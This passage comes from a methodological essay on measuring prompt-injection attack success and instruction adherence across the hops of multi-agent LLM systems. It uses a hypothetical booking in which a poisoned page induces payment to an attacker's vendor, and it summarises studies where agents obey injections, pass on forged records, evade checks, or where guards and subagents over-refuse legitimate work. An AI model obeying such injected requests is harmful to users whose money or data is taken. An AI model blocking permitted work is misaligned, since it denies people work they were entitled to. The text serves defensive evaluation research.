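Timing can also matter. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tests a single agent, not a hierarchy, and uses "depth" to mean the position of the poisoned result in the agent's series of tool calls. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when it was in the first tool result, 4 of 20 at the second, 2 of 20 at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth. Zero successes in 20 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. If deeper layers of a hierarchy also tend to read the attack later in the run, an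 evaluator who compares layers may be measuring the effect of timing.

### What counts as success

In the booking, the manager has the highest conditional hop rate, but this doesn't make it the weakest agent. The attacker succeeds at the manager's hop when the manager repeats a request, and at the orchestrator's hop when the orchestrator spends money. The manager also sees only the requests that the reader let through, in the reader's wording. To compare the two agents' resistance, the evaluator would have to give both the same report and the same opportunity to pay.

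Even "passes the request up" needs a definition. A reader might report that the page asks for a deposit to a firm that isn't on the approved list. A search for the word "QuickHold" would count this useful warning as passing the request up. Wang's method has a similar weakness. It puts a unique code in the attacker's text and counts an attack as carried out if the code appears in an outgoing tool call. An agent that quoted the code while explaining why it refused would count as having obeyed. Wang checked 22 compromised runs by hand and found no such case. The problem is likely to be more common in prose reports that summarise what an agent has read.

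At the last hop, the evaluator has to decide whether to count failed attempts. *Render Before Reading* (2026) scores the same AgentDojo attacks in two ways. The strict score requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right details, while the relaxed score also counts attempts with wrong or missing details. Suppose the orchestrator tried to pay QuickHold in nine more runs but entered the wrong account number. The strict ASR would stay at 9%, and the relaxed ASR would be 13.5%. The strict score measures loss in the test, but the relaxed score is better for judging whether the orchestrator resists the attack, because only luck stopped those nine payments.

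An attack can also fail because the agent stops to ask a question. *Render Before Reading* first recorded an ASR of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the traces showed that the agent often put off financial actions because it lacked details. Later tests used a system prompt telling the agent it had enough information to act. If the deployed orchestrator will have a user to ask, the evaluator should let it ask and count those runs separately. If it will run unattended, the evaluator should test it that way.

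Attacks with different goals need different success criteria, so their success rates can't be ranked against one another. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), which studies agents that analyse databases, sets a separate criterion for each goal. An attack meant to hijack the agent succeeds if it causes any unauthorised effect. An attack meant to mislead succeeds if the agent reports a figure within 10% of a target value. An attack meant to waste resources succeeds if the request takes more than five times the tokens or time of a normal one. If half of the wasteful attacks and a third of the hijackings succeeded, that wouldn't show that wasting resources is easier, because lowering the cutoff from five times to two could raise the attack success rate without any change in the agent's behaviour. The study therefore varies the cutoffs for misleading and wasteful attacks, and reports the full range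 of effects for hijackings.

Dong and colleagues faced the same difficulty. When the malicious request came directly from the user, attacks meant to exhaust resources succeeded in 100% of runs with all three GPT configurations, compared with 81% to 85% for harmful actions. But an exhaustion attack counted as successful if the run timed out or used up its retries, and larger models are more likely to time out because they write longer reasoning. They left exhaustion out of the injection tests because adding an injected task by itself increases time and retries.

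The evaluator should also run the attack check on the clean runs. The single-agent study of timing did this and found no false successes. But when Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested whether models would make the tool call an attacker wanted, two models made it in one scenario even after harmless text had replaced the injection. If the orchestrator sometimes paid QuickHold when no attack was present, some of the 18 payments might have happened without the attack.

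### Which runs to count

In the booking example, the reader opened the poisoned page in every attacked run. If it had opened the page in only 150 of the 200 runs, the ASR would still be 9% of attacked runs, but 12% of the runs in which the attack reached an agent. The reader's hop rate would be 60 of 150, or 40%. The 9% is the better estimate of how often the deployed system would pay, if its readers search in the same way. The 12% is a better measure of resistance because it excludes the 50 runs in which the reader never opened the page and so had no attack to resist.

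In Wang's tests with PDF files, GPT-5-mini never called the tool that opens the document, and its ASR and task completion rate were both 0%. Wang reports this as a tool-calling failure and excludes the model from further analysis of those tests. Reporting the ASR without the number of runs in which the model was exposed to the attack would have made it look completely resistant.

At one point, the same paper describes exposure as universal across 764 attacked runs, but that count includes 256 clean runs. The paper's 950 runs consist of 508 attacked text runs, those 256 clean text runs, and 186 further runs with PDFs and audio. The error doesn't change the ASR for each model, which uses a smaller denominator, but dividing all the successes by 764 would give a rate that is too low.

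The ASR also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per test case. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes try several attacks on each pair of user task and attacker's goal, and count the pair as a success for the attacker if any of them works. Suppose the 200 attacked runs were four attempts at each of 50 such pairs. The ASR per attempt would still be 9%, but the 18 payments would fall in 5 to 18 of the pairs, giving an ASR per pair of 10% to 36%. The rate per pair is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

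Some runs end before a hop has been fully tested. Suppose that, of the 45 runs in which the request reached the orchestrator, a time limit stopped 5 before the orchestrator decided about the payment. Its hop rate would be 18 out of 45 (40%) with the stopped runs included, or 18 out of 40 (45%) without them. Including them counts them as resistance, which makes the orchestrator look safer than the evidence allows. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measures how far an attack spreads through agents' memories, handles such runs with a method from survival analysis. If a run ends soon after the attack reached its deepest hop, the study marks the depth as censored, meaning the attack got at least that far and might have gone further.

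### A hop that nothing reaches

Wang's most useful results are counts for successive stages of the same runs. In one scenario, the first agent reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to shared memory, and the second agent reads the summary and sends a report. Wang recorded whether the code in the attacker's text appeared in what the first agent read, in what it wrote to memory, in what the second agent read from memory, and in an outgoing tool call.

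GPT-5-mini had 20 runs in this scenario. The first agent read the code in all 20 and wrote it to memory in 3. In each of those 3 runs, the second agent read the code and it reached an outgoing call. The ASR was therefore 15%, with hop rates of 15% for writing the code to memory and 100% for acting on it. A first agent that copied everything and a second agent that usually refused could have produced the same ASR. These runs give a developer no evidence that GPT-5-mini catches attacks as the second agent, but three runs are too few to estimate its rate well. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 3 is 44% to 100%.

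With Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles, the first agent never wrote the code to memory in 20 runs. Wang's table lists 0% for each later stage, which is correct as a share of all 20 runs. But the second agent's conditional hop rate is undefined (0/0) because it had no chance to obey or resist, so an evaluator should report that rate as "not reached".

Wang later tested that hop with GPT-4o-mini in the first role, Claude Haiku in the second, and the attack in a PDF. GPT-4o-mini wrote the code to memory in all three runs, and Claude Haiku put it in an outgoing call in two of them. Three runs are too few to establish how often Claude Haiku follows the attack (the confidence interval is 21% to 94%), and the test used a different kind of document from the original. Still, the result means the earlier 0% can't be taken as evidence that the second agent would always resist. If a developer relied on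 that 0% and replaced the first agent with a cheaper model, the change could expose a weakness that the 20 clean results didn't reveal.

The same tests suggest that a hop rate depends on both the agent that sends the message and the agent that receives it. When GPT-4o-mini summarized a PDF containing visible text from the attacker, a second GPT-4o-mini passed on the code in none of three runs. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GPT-4o-mini passed on the code in all three. Wang's tentative explanation is that DeepSeek copied the attacker's request into memory, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it and made it less explicit. With three runs each, this is also only a hypothesis, but it's a good reason to record which model wrote the message that reached a hop.

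In the booking example, a new reader that stopped all 200 requests would reduce the ASR to zero but leave the manager and the orchestrator untested. To measure a rate for the orchestrator, the evaluator would have to put the request into reports from the manager, either written for the test or recorded from earlier runs. The evaluator should report this result on a separate line, with its own entry point, and exclude it from the ASR for web pages.

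### Rival definitions of utility under attack

The 200 attacked runs in the booking fall into four groups:

| | QuickHold paid | QuickHold not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Booking completed | 12 | 128 |
| Booking not completed | 6 | 54 |

Researchers combine these groups in different ways, sometimes under the same name.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utility under attack, loose | (12 + 128) ÷ 200 | 70% |
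| Utility under attack, strict | 128 ÷ 200 | 64% |
| Untargeted attack success | (12 + 6 + 54) ÷ 200 | 36% |
| Targeted attack success (ASR) | (12 + 6) ÷ 200 | 9% |
| Joint attack success | 12 ÷ 200 | 6% |
| Benign utility × (1 − ASR) | 0.80 × 0.91 | 72.8% |

AgentDojo uses the strict definition. The 64% figure is correct only if paying QuickHold is the only adversarial side effect. If the reader had also sent the client's name to QuickHold in some of the 128 runs, the strict figure would be lower. *ChatInject* (2025) and *Kairos* (2026) use the loose definition, describing utility under attack only as completing the user's task while an attack is present. ASR and loose utility together don't determine how many runs were both useful and safe, although *ChatInject* argues that they give a full picture because ASR already covers whether the attack succeeded. With an ASR of 9% and a loose utility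 of 70%, anywhere from 61% to 70% of runs could have been both useful and safe, so the evaluator has to count those runs directly.

Readers can sometimes detect the loose definition from the figures alone, because under the strict one, utility under attack and ASR can't add up to more than 100%. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports 98.52% utility under attack and 12.59% ASR for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo's banking tasks. These add up to about 111%, so at least 11% of runs must have served both the user and the attacker. For GPT-5 nano, utility was higher under attack (90.20%) than without one (80.41%). This doesn't mean that attacks make an agent safer or more useful, because the researchers trained a model to write the attacks, rewarded it for those that left the user's task complete, and gave it up to 260 evaluations per pair of user task and attacker's goal.

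Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes call one minus utility under attack the untargeted attack success rate. In the booking example this is 36%, but the name can mislead because 20% of clean runs also fail. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on computer-use agents, likewise notes that an individual run that fails under attack may have failed for other reasons. Running the same tasks with and without the attack helps the evaluator see which outcomes changed.

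*SIR* counts an attack as successful only if the same run also completes the user's task. This criterion makes sense for an attacker who wants to escape the user's notice, although *SIR* points out that it doesn't establish whether the agent warned the user. But it leaves out losses that matter to a defender, such as the six QuickHold payments in failed bookings, each of which cost the user as much as any of the other twelve.

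The choice of success criterion can also change how models compare. Mayoral-Vilches tested two models on 64 attacked AgentDojo runs each. The attacker succeeded in 18 runs with the small open model Qwen3.5-4B and in 7 with alias3-mini, a larger security model. Qwen completed the user's task in 43 runs, 35 of them securely, so the user's task and the attack both succeeded in 8. For alias3-mini the figures were 55 and 48, so both succeeded in 7. The smaller model is much worse by ordinary ASR, at 28% against 11%, but the two are nearly equal by the joint criterion, at 12.5% and 11%, because Qwen often failed the user's task when it obeyed the attacker.

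The product in the last row is a summary measure that *Kairos* reports, and it does not count tasks completed under attack. In the booking, it is 72.8%, which is higher than the share of attacked runs that completed the task. A system that stopped work whenever it detected an attack would have an ASR of zero and could keep its benign utility of 80%, so its product would be 80% even if it never completed an attacked task. In one set of results for the *Kairos* defence, benign utility fell only from 53.3% to 51.7%, while utility under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Only the second drop shows how much utility users lost when their agents met an attack.

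Benign utility and utility under attack should also weight tasks the same way. AgentDojo's benign utility counts each user task once, but its security cases repeat a task for every attacker goal in the same environment. In the first version, banking accounts for 16% of the user tasks but 23% of the security cases, because it has more attacker goals. If an agent is unusually good or bad at banking tasks, the two utilities will differ even if the attacks have no effect. *Render Before Reading* avoids this by removing the attack but keeping the full schedule of task and goal pairs, so its clean runs repeat each task as often as its attacked runs do.

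Dong and colleagues report ASR by entry point, but their main results give utility only for clean runs. In those runs, most of the 23 combinations of planner and executor models completed around 65% of tasks or more. The planner mattered more than the executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, utility was only about 30% with either of two Gemini models as executor. Attacks through the planner's input succeeded 82.0% of the time against the GPT hierarchy, but the main results don't show how often it still finished the user's work during those attacks.

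Clean utility also depends on how many rounds the planner and executor are allowed. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5-nano as executor, clean utility was about 72% in the main test and 86.6% in a test that allowed more rounds. Clean and attacked runs therefore need the same limit, or a difference in utility may come from the limit rather than the attack.

### What a low attack success rate can cost

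An agent can have a low ASR because it is bad at its work. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection redirected them. A manager that loses half of what the reader tells it will also lose half of the QuickHold requests, and its hop rate will look better than a competent manager's.

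A defence can have a similar effect. Mayoral-Vilches tested several guards on a small model built for security work, using 32 AgentDojo tasks, with 32 clean runs and 64 attacked runs per guard. The guards inspected tool results and proposed actions, and could block the agent. One guard scored the text in a single pass, without writing out an answer. It cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, a 75% reduction in ASR. But it also cut completed benign tasks in the clean runs from 23 to 13 of 32, a loss of more than 40% that ASR doesn't measure.

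With a second guard, which generated a written judgement, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 benign tasks. This guard was better on both measures, but reporting only ASR would have made the difference look trivial. A fixed text filter had the lowest ASR, with no successful attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks with it, compared with 42 without a guard.

Benign utility would not have revealed every such loss. In a different test, Mayoral-Vilches gave models tool results that contained an attack along with facts the user needed, and let a guard refuse the whole result. With alias3-mini and its own guard, unwanted tool requests fell from 11 to 3 of 165, but completed tasks under attack fell from 154 to 17 of 165 because the guard refused the facts along with the attack. On the clean controls, the model completed 69 of 70 tasks with and without the guard,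 so an evaluator who reported only benign utility and unwanted requests would have called the guard a clear improvement. These tests used single agents, but a guard between the reader and the manager could discard a whole report in the same way, including the approved room at $430.

Each per-hop attack rate therefore needs a matching rate for legitimate content. In the booking, the evaluator could add a genuine request for a $50 deposit to an approved vendor to some pages and count how often the reader and the manager pass it on. A reader that removes every mention of a deposit would score perfectly against QuickHold but cause bookings to fail. The evaluator also needs to count subagent refusals separately, because whether a refusal is right depends on the root instructions.

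Utility also depends on what happens after a block. *APEX* (2026), a study of another defence, traced 813 failures to complete the user's task among 5,486 attacked cases. In 597 of them, the defence had blocked nothing the task needed, and the agent didn't finish. When the defence blocked an injected action, it normally told the agent to continue with the user's task. Without that instruction, utility under attack fell from 85.1% to 62.2% on one benchmark and from 75.5% to 48.2% on another. In a hierarchy, the agent that a guard blocks may not be the one that can replan. If a guard stops the reader and the manager receives an empty report with no explanation, it may conclude that no rooms are available. The trace should record which agent learned of the block and what it did next, so that the evaluator can distinguish a failed search from a block that no agent tried to recover from.

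## How hop scores combine into an end-to-end score

Testing one agent takes fewer resources than running a whole hierarchy, so an evaluator with a score for every hop will want to use them to predict the system's end-to-end score. In the 200 attacked bookings, the product of the conditional hop rates exactly equalled the attack success rate because all the rates came from the same runs. Adherence rates can be multiplied in the same way, but combining scores from separate tests requires further assumptions.

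### The exact rule

Take the first three hops of the booking. The orchestrator's brief adheres if it states the $500 limit, the manager's brief adheres if it does the same, and the reader's report adheres if it recommends only rooms within the limit. The chance that all three adhere is:

P(all adhere) = P(first adheres) × P(second adheres, given that the first did) × P(third adheres, given that the first two did)

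This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any agents. The second and third factors are conditional hop rates, so the manager's rate is calculated only from runs in which the orchestrator stated the limit.

Using the manager's rate over all runs gives the wrong end-to-end score because it counts the orchestrator's omissions twice. Suppose the orchestrator states the limit in 90% of runs. The manager repeats it in 90% of the runs where it receives it, and never in the others. The limit then reaches the reader in 81% of runs. An evaluator who scored the manager over all runs would also get 81%, multiply it by the orchestrator's 90%, and forecast 73%.

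Multiplying the hops' overall adherence rates is correct if the hops are independent, meaning that each one adheres equally often whatever happens at the others. Testing the manager in isolation avoids counting the orchestrator's omissions twice, because the evaluator always puts the limit in the brief, but the manager may do worse with the orchestrator's less tidy briefs.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies attacks that plant a false memory for an agent to use later. It multiplies three rates: the share of attacks that write the memory, the share of written memories that the agent retrieves, and the share of retrieved memories that it uses. For one retrieval method, the product is exact because each rate is conditional on the stages before it. For another, the paper reuses the usage rate from the first method and labels the product approximate.

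How far the product misses depends on how strongly the hops are correlated. For two hops with overall rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula:

P(both adhere) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two hops each adhere 95% of the time, multiplying their scores gives an end-to-end score of 90.3%. If adherence at the two hops has a correlation of 0.5, the true score is 92.6%. Lin and colleagues also show that the same correlation matters more late in a run. For example, a hop might adhere 95% of the time overall, with a correlation of 0.2 between its adherence and whether all earlier hops adhered. Its adherence rate in runs with no earlier failures is then about 96% if 95% of runs reach it without a failure, and about 98% if only 63% do.

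They measured this kind of correlation in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. With both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed if every earlier step had succeeded. Beyond the first few steps, the product underestimated how many runs were still free of failures. In a separate test with chains of questions, they found only weak evidence of a correlation, in one of four conditions. Both tests concern successive steps, not handovers between agents.

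*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested an actual handoff between two agents in 18,000 runs scored by code. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which at least one failed. Each agent met its requirements in about 61% of runs, so multiplying those rates would predict that both succeed in less than 40% of runs. The measured overlap in failures implies that both succeed in about 60%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the correlation between failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference.

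If hop outcomes are positively correlated, the hops are more likely to all adhere or all fail than if they were independent. Multiplying the hops' adherence rates therefore underestimates end-to-end adherence in a chain where every hop has to adhere. In a series of checks, where a violation gets through only if every check misses it, multiplying the miss rates underestimates how often violations get through.

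### Bounds without independence

Even when the correlations between hops are unknown, the hop rates limit the share of runs that adhere at every hop. That share can't exceed the lowest hop rate, and it can't be lower than 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that is negative. For example, if three hops each fail in 50 of the same 1,000 runs, the number of runs that adhere at every hop ranges from 850, when no two failures fall in the same run, to 950, when all the failures fall in the same 50 runs.

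| Hops, each adhering in 95% of runs | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 85.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

With three hops, a forecast that assumes independence can be too high by at most 0.7 points, but too low by more than 9. With ten hops, it can be almost 10 points too high. With 20, the lower bound on the end-to-end score is zero.

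These bounds apply only if all the rates describe the same population of runs. A manager's 95% on ordinary bookings and a reader's 95% on difficult ones can't be combined into a bound. The rates are also estimates, and small errors compound over many hops. If the true rate is 97% instead of 95%, the product for ten hops is 73.7% instead of 59.9%.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) gives a way to include this uncertainty in the end-to-end score without assuming independence. It adds the upper limits on the hops' failure rates, and separately adds the chances that those limits are wrong. If tests show, with 98% confidence for each hop, that three hops each fail at most 5% of the time, then the chain fails at most 15% of the time, with 94% confidence.

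An evaluator can narrow the bounds on the end-to-end score by recording which hops follow instructions in the same run. Bhardwaj and colleagues use an optimisation method to find the lowest end-to-end success rate consistent with the measurements. For a four-stage system, the success rates of single stages and pairs guaranteed an end-to-end rate of at least 24.6%. Adding the rates at which three stages succeeded together raised this minimum to 41.2%. Bhardwaj and colleagues advise against fitting a standard correlation model and certifying its result, because if the model has the wrong form, more data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

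### When a later hop repairs the failure

The calculation so far treats a failed hop as final, but an agent that still has the user's instruction may restore it. A simple model has two states, one in which the limit is in force and one in which it is lost. Suppose that each hop loses a limit that was in force 5% of the time, and restores a lost one 20% of the time:

- After one hop, the limit is in force in 95% of runs.
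- After two, it is in force in 95% × 95% + 5% × 20% = 91.25%.
- After three, it is in force in 91.25% × 95% + 8.75% × 20% = 88.4%.

For n hops with these rates, the end-to-end score is 80% + 20% × 0.75ⁿ. After ten hops the score is 81.1%, compared with 59.9% without repair, and it never falls below 80%. A modest repair rate can therefore raise the score more than a small reduction in the loss rate.

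The limit is in force after the third hop in 88.4% of runs, but the share of runs that never lost it is still 85.7%. The difference matters if an agent can act while the limit is missing, because restoring the limit doesn't undo a payment made without it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) adds a third state for irreversible failure, which a run can't leave. In the paper's illustration, at each step there is a 3% chance of introducing an error and a 5% chance that an uncorrected error becomes irreversible. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure if no errors are repaired, and about 60% do if each step repairs 25% of them.

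The model's main weakness is that it assumes a constant repair rate. In the booking, the orchestrator can check any offer against the user's message, but the reader has only the manager's brief and can't restore a limit that the brief left out. Repair is therefore more likely on the way up than on the way down, and an evaluator should estimate it separately for each hop. An earlier error can also make the next one more likely. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite results for a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference.

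Two studies found that agents often failed to recover from errors. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents. Of these 15,882 faults, 89.4% had a recorded effect later in the run, and about a tenth of those runs still completed the task. In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, 72% contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. An evaluator can't calculate a repair rate from failed runs because successful repairs tend to be missing from them. Measuring that rate requires removing the limit at a chosen hop and counting how often a later agent restores it.

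*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a larger model of this kind to recorded agent runs, with success and fatal failure as the two final states. The same approach could use "limit in force" and "limit lost" as states, but the trace would have to show which one applied after each hop.

### Branches, checks and votes

An orchestrator may run several subagents at once. If any one of them can break a root instruction alone, the arithmetic is the same as for a chain. For example, four readers might each be able to make payments and each adhere in 95% of runs. All four then adhere in 81.5% of runs if their failures are independent, and in 80% to 95% of runs otherwise.

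Some instructions can be broken even though every branch keeps to its own limit. If the orchestrator gives two subagents the full $500 budget each, and each spends $300, neither has exceeded its limit, but the system has spent $600. No combination of the two scores reveals this. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that can't reach a forbidden result separately may be able to reach it by combining their capabilities.

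Security guarantees can fail at the same boundary. CaMeL is a defence that tracks the origin of each value an agent uses and checks it against a policy before a tool call. If each agent has its own CaMeL but the agents exchange ordinary prose, a value from an untrusted tool can enter the instruction to a subagent, which then treats it as trusted (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The guarantee covers the whole system only if the agents also pass along the record of each value's origin.

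A check can stop a bad branch. In that case:

P(violation gets through) = P(a branch breaks the instruction) × P(the check misses it, given that the branch did)

The evaluator has to measure the check on violations that the branches produce. The check's accuracy on ordinary reports is a poor measure of how well it catches violations, because most of those reports have none. If there are several checks, the evaluator also has to measure each later one on the violations that the earlier ones missed. Two checks that each miss 10% of violations let through 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

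Multiplying per-hop rates can give the wrong end-to-end rate. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures in the first report of a four-agent financial pipeline and placed an automatic check at each of the three handovers. The checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the figures. Based on the product of the miss rates, 10.6% should have survived all three checks, but 16.2% did.

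Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and reformatting that the checks did not recognise. Their data also suggest that the later checks mostly caught figures that the first had already caught. All three together caught 76.9%, 1.5 percentage points more than the first alone. If the misses had been independent, the second and third checks would have caught more than half of the figures the first missed, but they caught about 6%.

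Voting is a common way to combine branches, and it depends on the branches failing independently. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of the same model judged a teammate in the card game Hanabi. With Claude models, all three were wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

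The voting procedure can itself fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, express the system's failure rate as v + (1 − v)m, where v is the chance that the procedure fails and m is the chance that too many agents fail for the vote to be right. If v is 5%, the system fails at least 5% of the time, however good the agents are. They tested a vote among three models that read hazard statements from chemical safety pages. They forecast a failure rate of 3.6% to 6.2% from the models' separate results. The measured rate was 1.2% to 5.0%, so the forecast was roughly right but pessimistic. It predicted about three runs in which the two weaker models failed together, but there were none, which could be luck with only nine substances. The vote's only failure happened when one model's call was lost and the other two had to agree, which the forecast had not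 included.

Sending the same information by a second route can help more than adding another vote. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, flat systems completed 53.0% of tasks despite message faults, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies. The advantage came mainly from runs where the evidence could still reach the deciding agent by another path. In the booking example, sending the user's original message to both the manager and the reader would give the $500 limit a second path.

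### A composed system tested against its parts

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, compared coding agents that searched a store of files themselves with the same agents when they delegated the search. The agents answered 180 two-option questions about fictional facts. The attacked stores contained both the genuine record and forged material that supported the wrong answer. Wang and Mannby designed most of the forgeries so that a careful reader could detect them. They counted a "harmful revision" when an agent answered correctly without the forgery but gave the forged answer with it.

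The experiment had five arms:

- Orchestrator alone: the strong model searches the store itself.
- Weak reader alone: a cheaper model searches the store itself.
- Delegated: the strong model sends the cheaper one to search, and answers from its report.
- Same-tier: the strong model delegates to another instance of itself.
- Clean store: the strong model delegates to the cheaper one, but there is no forgery.

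In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 delegated to Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra. Wang and Mannby also built a small reference system to control more of the details. The table shows the number of harmful revisions out of 180, unless otherwise stated, and uses their labels for the kinds of forgery. A dash means they did not run that arm.

| System and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weak reader alone | Delegated | Same-tier |
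|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, volume | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Reference, stacked | 27 | – | 149 | – |
| Reference, volume | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

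With a clean store, delegation produced no harmful revisions in either product. Harmful revisions were also rare when the subagent was from the same tier as the model delegating to it. In the reference system, Claude Opus 4.6 made 4 harmful revisions with another Opus 4.6 as its subagent, and between 98 and 148 with each of three weaker subagents. Together, these results are good evidence that delegation alone didn't cause the failures. Most of them required a weaker subagent.

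Wang and Mannby report only two harmful revisions in 1,080 trials in which the orchestrator worked alone. The orchestrator failed at most once in five rows of their table, and the total covers four of those rows. It failed much more often in the remaining four rows of the table. When a forgery contained nothing that readers could detect, the orchestrator failed in at least 175 of 180 trials in both products, and delegation made no significant difference. The result therefore concerns attacks that a strong model would catch and a weaker one would not.

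For the gloss forgery in Claude Code, the weak reader failed on 22 facts when tested alone and the system failed on 20, but these were mostly different facts. Only 5 were in both sets, against 2.4 expected if the failures were independent. For the stacked forgery, the system failed on 57 of the 136 facts that the weak reader got wrong, almost exactly the 56.7 expected. In Codex, it failed on 20 of 58, against 14.2 expected, and only this overlap was statistically significant. The system also failed on 15, 18 and 24 facts, respectively, that the weak reader got right.

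Part of the mismatch is noise. When Wang and Mannby repeated measurements of the same fact, the two results disagreed in 13.0% of 3,652 pairs, and most comparisons used one run per fact. The weak reader's task also differed between the two arms: alone, it chose between two answers, but as a subagent it summarised the store's contents, following the orchestrator's brief. Its solo score was therefore not the conditional rate that the chain rule requires.

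In Claude Code, Wang and Mannby could read the subagent's reports. With the stacked forgery, 96 of 180 reports mentioned what was suspicious about the forged record. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer after 21 of the 96 reports that included this warning and 54 of the 84 that omitted it. When the orchestrator read the record itself, it identified the problem every time and gave the wrong answer once. Most of the failures followed reports that omitted the warning, but the orchestrator also failed after some reports that included it. With the gloss forgery, reports that omitted the warning did not lead to significantly more failures, so missing warnings may not explain failures in general.

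Another possible explanation is that the orchestrator checks less when it delegates. With the stacked forgery, it averaged 6.3 turns of tool use when it searched the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby treat this as a hypothesis because they didn't force or forbid any checks.

A separate simulation by Wang and Mannby measured how often the next agent passed an error on. An attacker tried to mislead a worker, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator that could not see the source. When the worker was honest, five aggregator models made no errors in 780 trials. When the attacker had fooled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. When the aggregators were also given the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, even though the workers were still wrong. Their conditional hop rate was therefore 99% without the source and zero with it.

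The study measures whether agents adopt false records, not whether they disobey instructions. The two can be connected, since an agent trying to follow the operator's rule could still pay QuickHold if a forged file listed it as an approved vendor. But the agents resisted explicit injected instructions wherever Wang and Mannby tested this, so we can't use these counts to predict how often the planted deposit request would succeed.

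The rule in the paper's title, that a system is as safe as its weakest agent, doesn't fit every result either. With the stacked forgery in Claude Code, the system failed on 75 facts and its weakest agent on 136. In Codex, the volume forgery never succeeded. Most rows have no result for the weak reader alone, so they can't be used to test the rule. The aggregators with access to the source were much safer than the workers below them. The weakest agent's score is a useful warning, but the results don't support using it as the system's score.

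### When a product is a fair forecast

The product of the hop scores is a reasonable forecast of the end-to-end score if there are few hops, any failure breaks the instruction permanently, and the evaluator measured each hop with the kind of input it will get in use. The forecast is safest when the hops are very reliable. Three hops at 99% give a product of 97.0%, and the true figure must be between 97% and 99%, so the independence assumption hardly matters.

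Hop measurements can also help compare designs before anyone builds them all. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent's output changed when an error entered its input, then combined these responses along the workflow to forecast how strongly the error would affect the final output. The forecast ranking of test conditions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. But the method forecasts how much the output changes, not the probability that a run breaks a rule.

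The evaluator needs composed runs if branches share a budget, if agents check or vote on one another's work, or if a later agent may repair a failure at a rate nobody has measured. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open theoretical problem the question of when a multi-agent system is more or less reliable than its parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents as they will be deployed and testing them in a sandbox over multiple rounds of interaction.

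A release decision can require fewer tests with end-to-end runs than with separate hop tests. Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that a three-hop system breaks an instruction in at most 5% of runs. If the end-to-end runs are independent samples of the tasks the system will face, 59 runs without a violation are enough. To reach the same conclusion from separate hop tests without assuming that hops are independent, the evaluator could divide both the 5% violation limit and the 5% chance of error equally among the hops. Each hop would then need 244 tests without a failure, or 732 in total. Those tests would also need realistic inputs, and collecting them usually means running the system.

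A composed result applies only to the models, layout and tasks that produced it. If the developer wants to replace the reader with a cheaper model, a hop test can quickly rule out a bad candidate. But the evaluator has to repeat the composed runs before relying on the new system.

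## Counting over-deference and over-refusal by subagents

Over-deference is obeying an instruction from another agent that a higher-priority instruction forbids. A subagent that carries out every order will break a root instruction as soon as it receives a brief that conflicts with one. Over-refusal is refusing an authorised and permitted instruction from another agent. A subagent that refuses whenever it has a doubt stays within every limit but leaves much of the work undone. Both errors concern root adherence, not local adherence.

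### Two errors, two denominators

Each error can happen with only one kind of instruction, so each rate needs its own denominator:

Over-deference rate = forbidden instructions obeyed ÷ forbidden instructions received

Over-refusal rate = permitted instructions refused ÷ permitted instructions received

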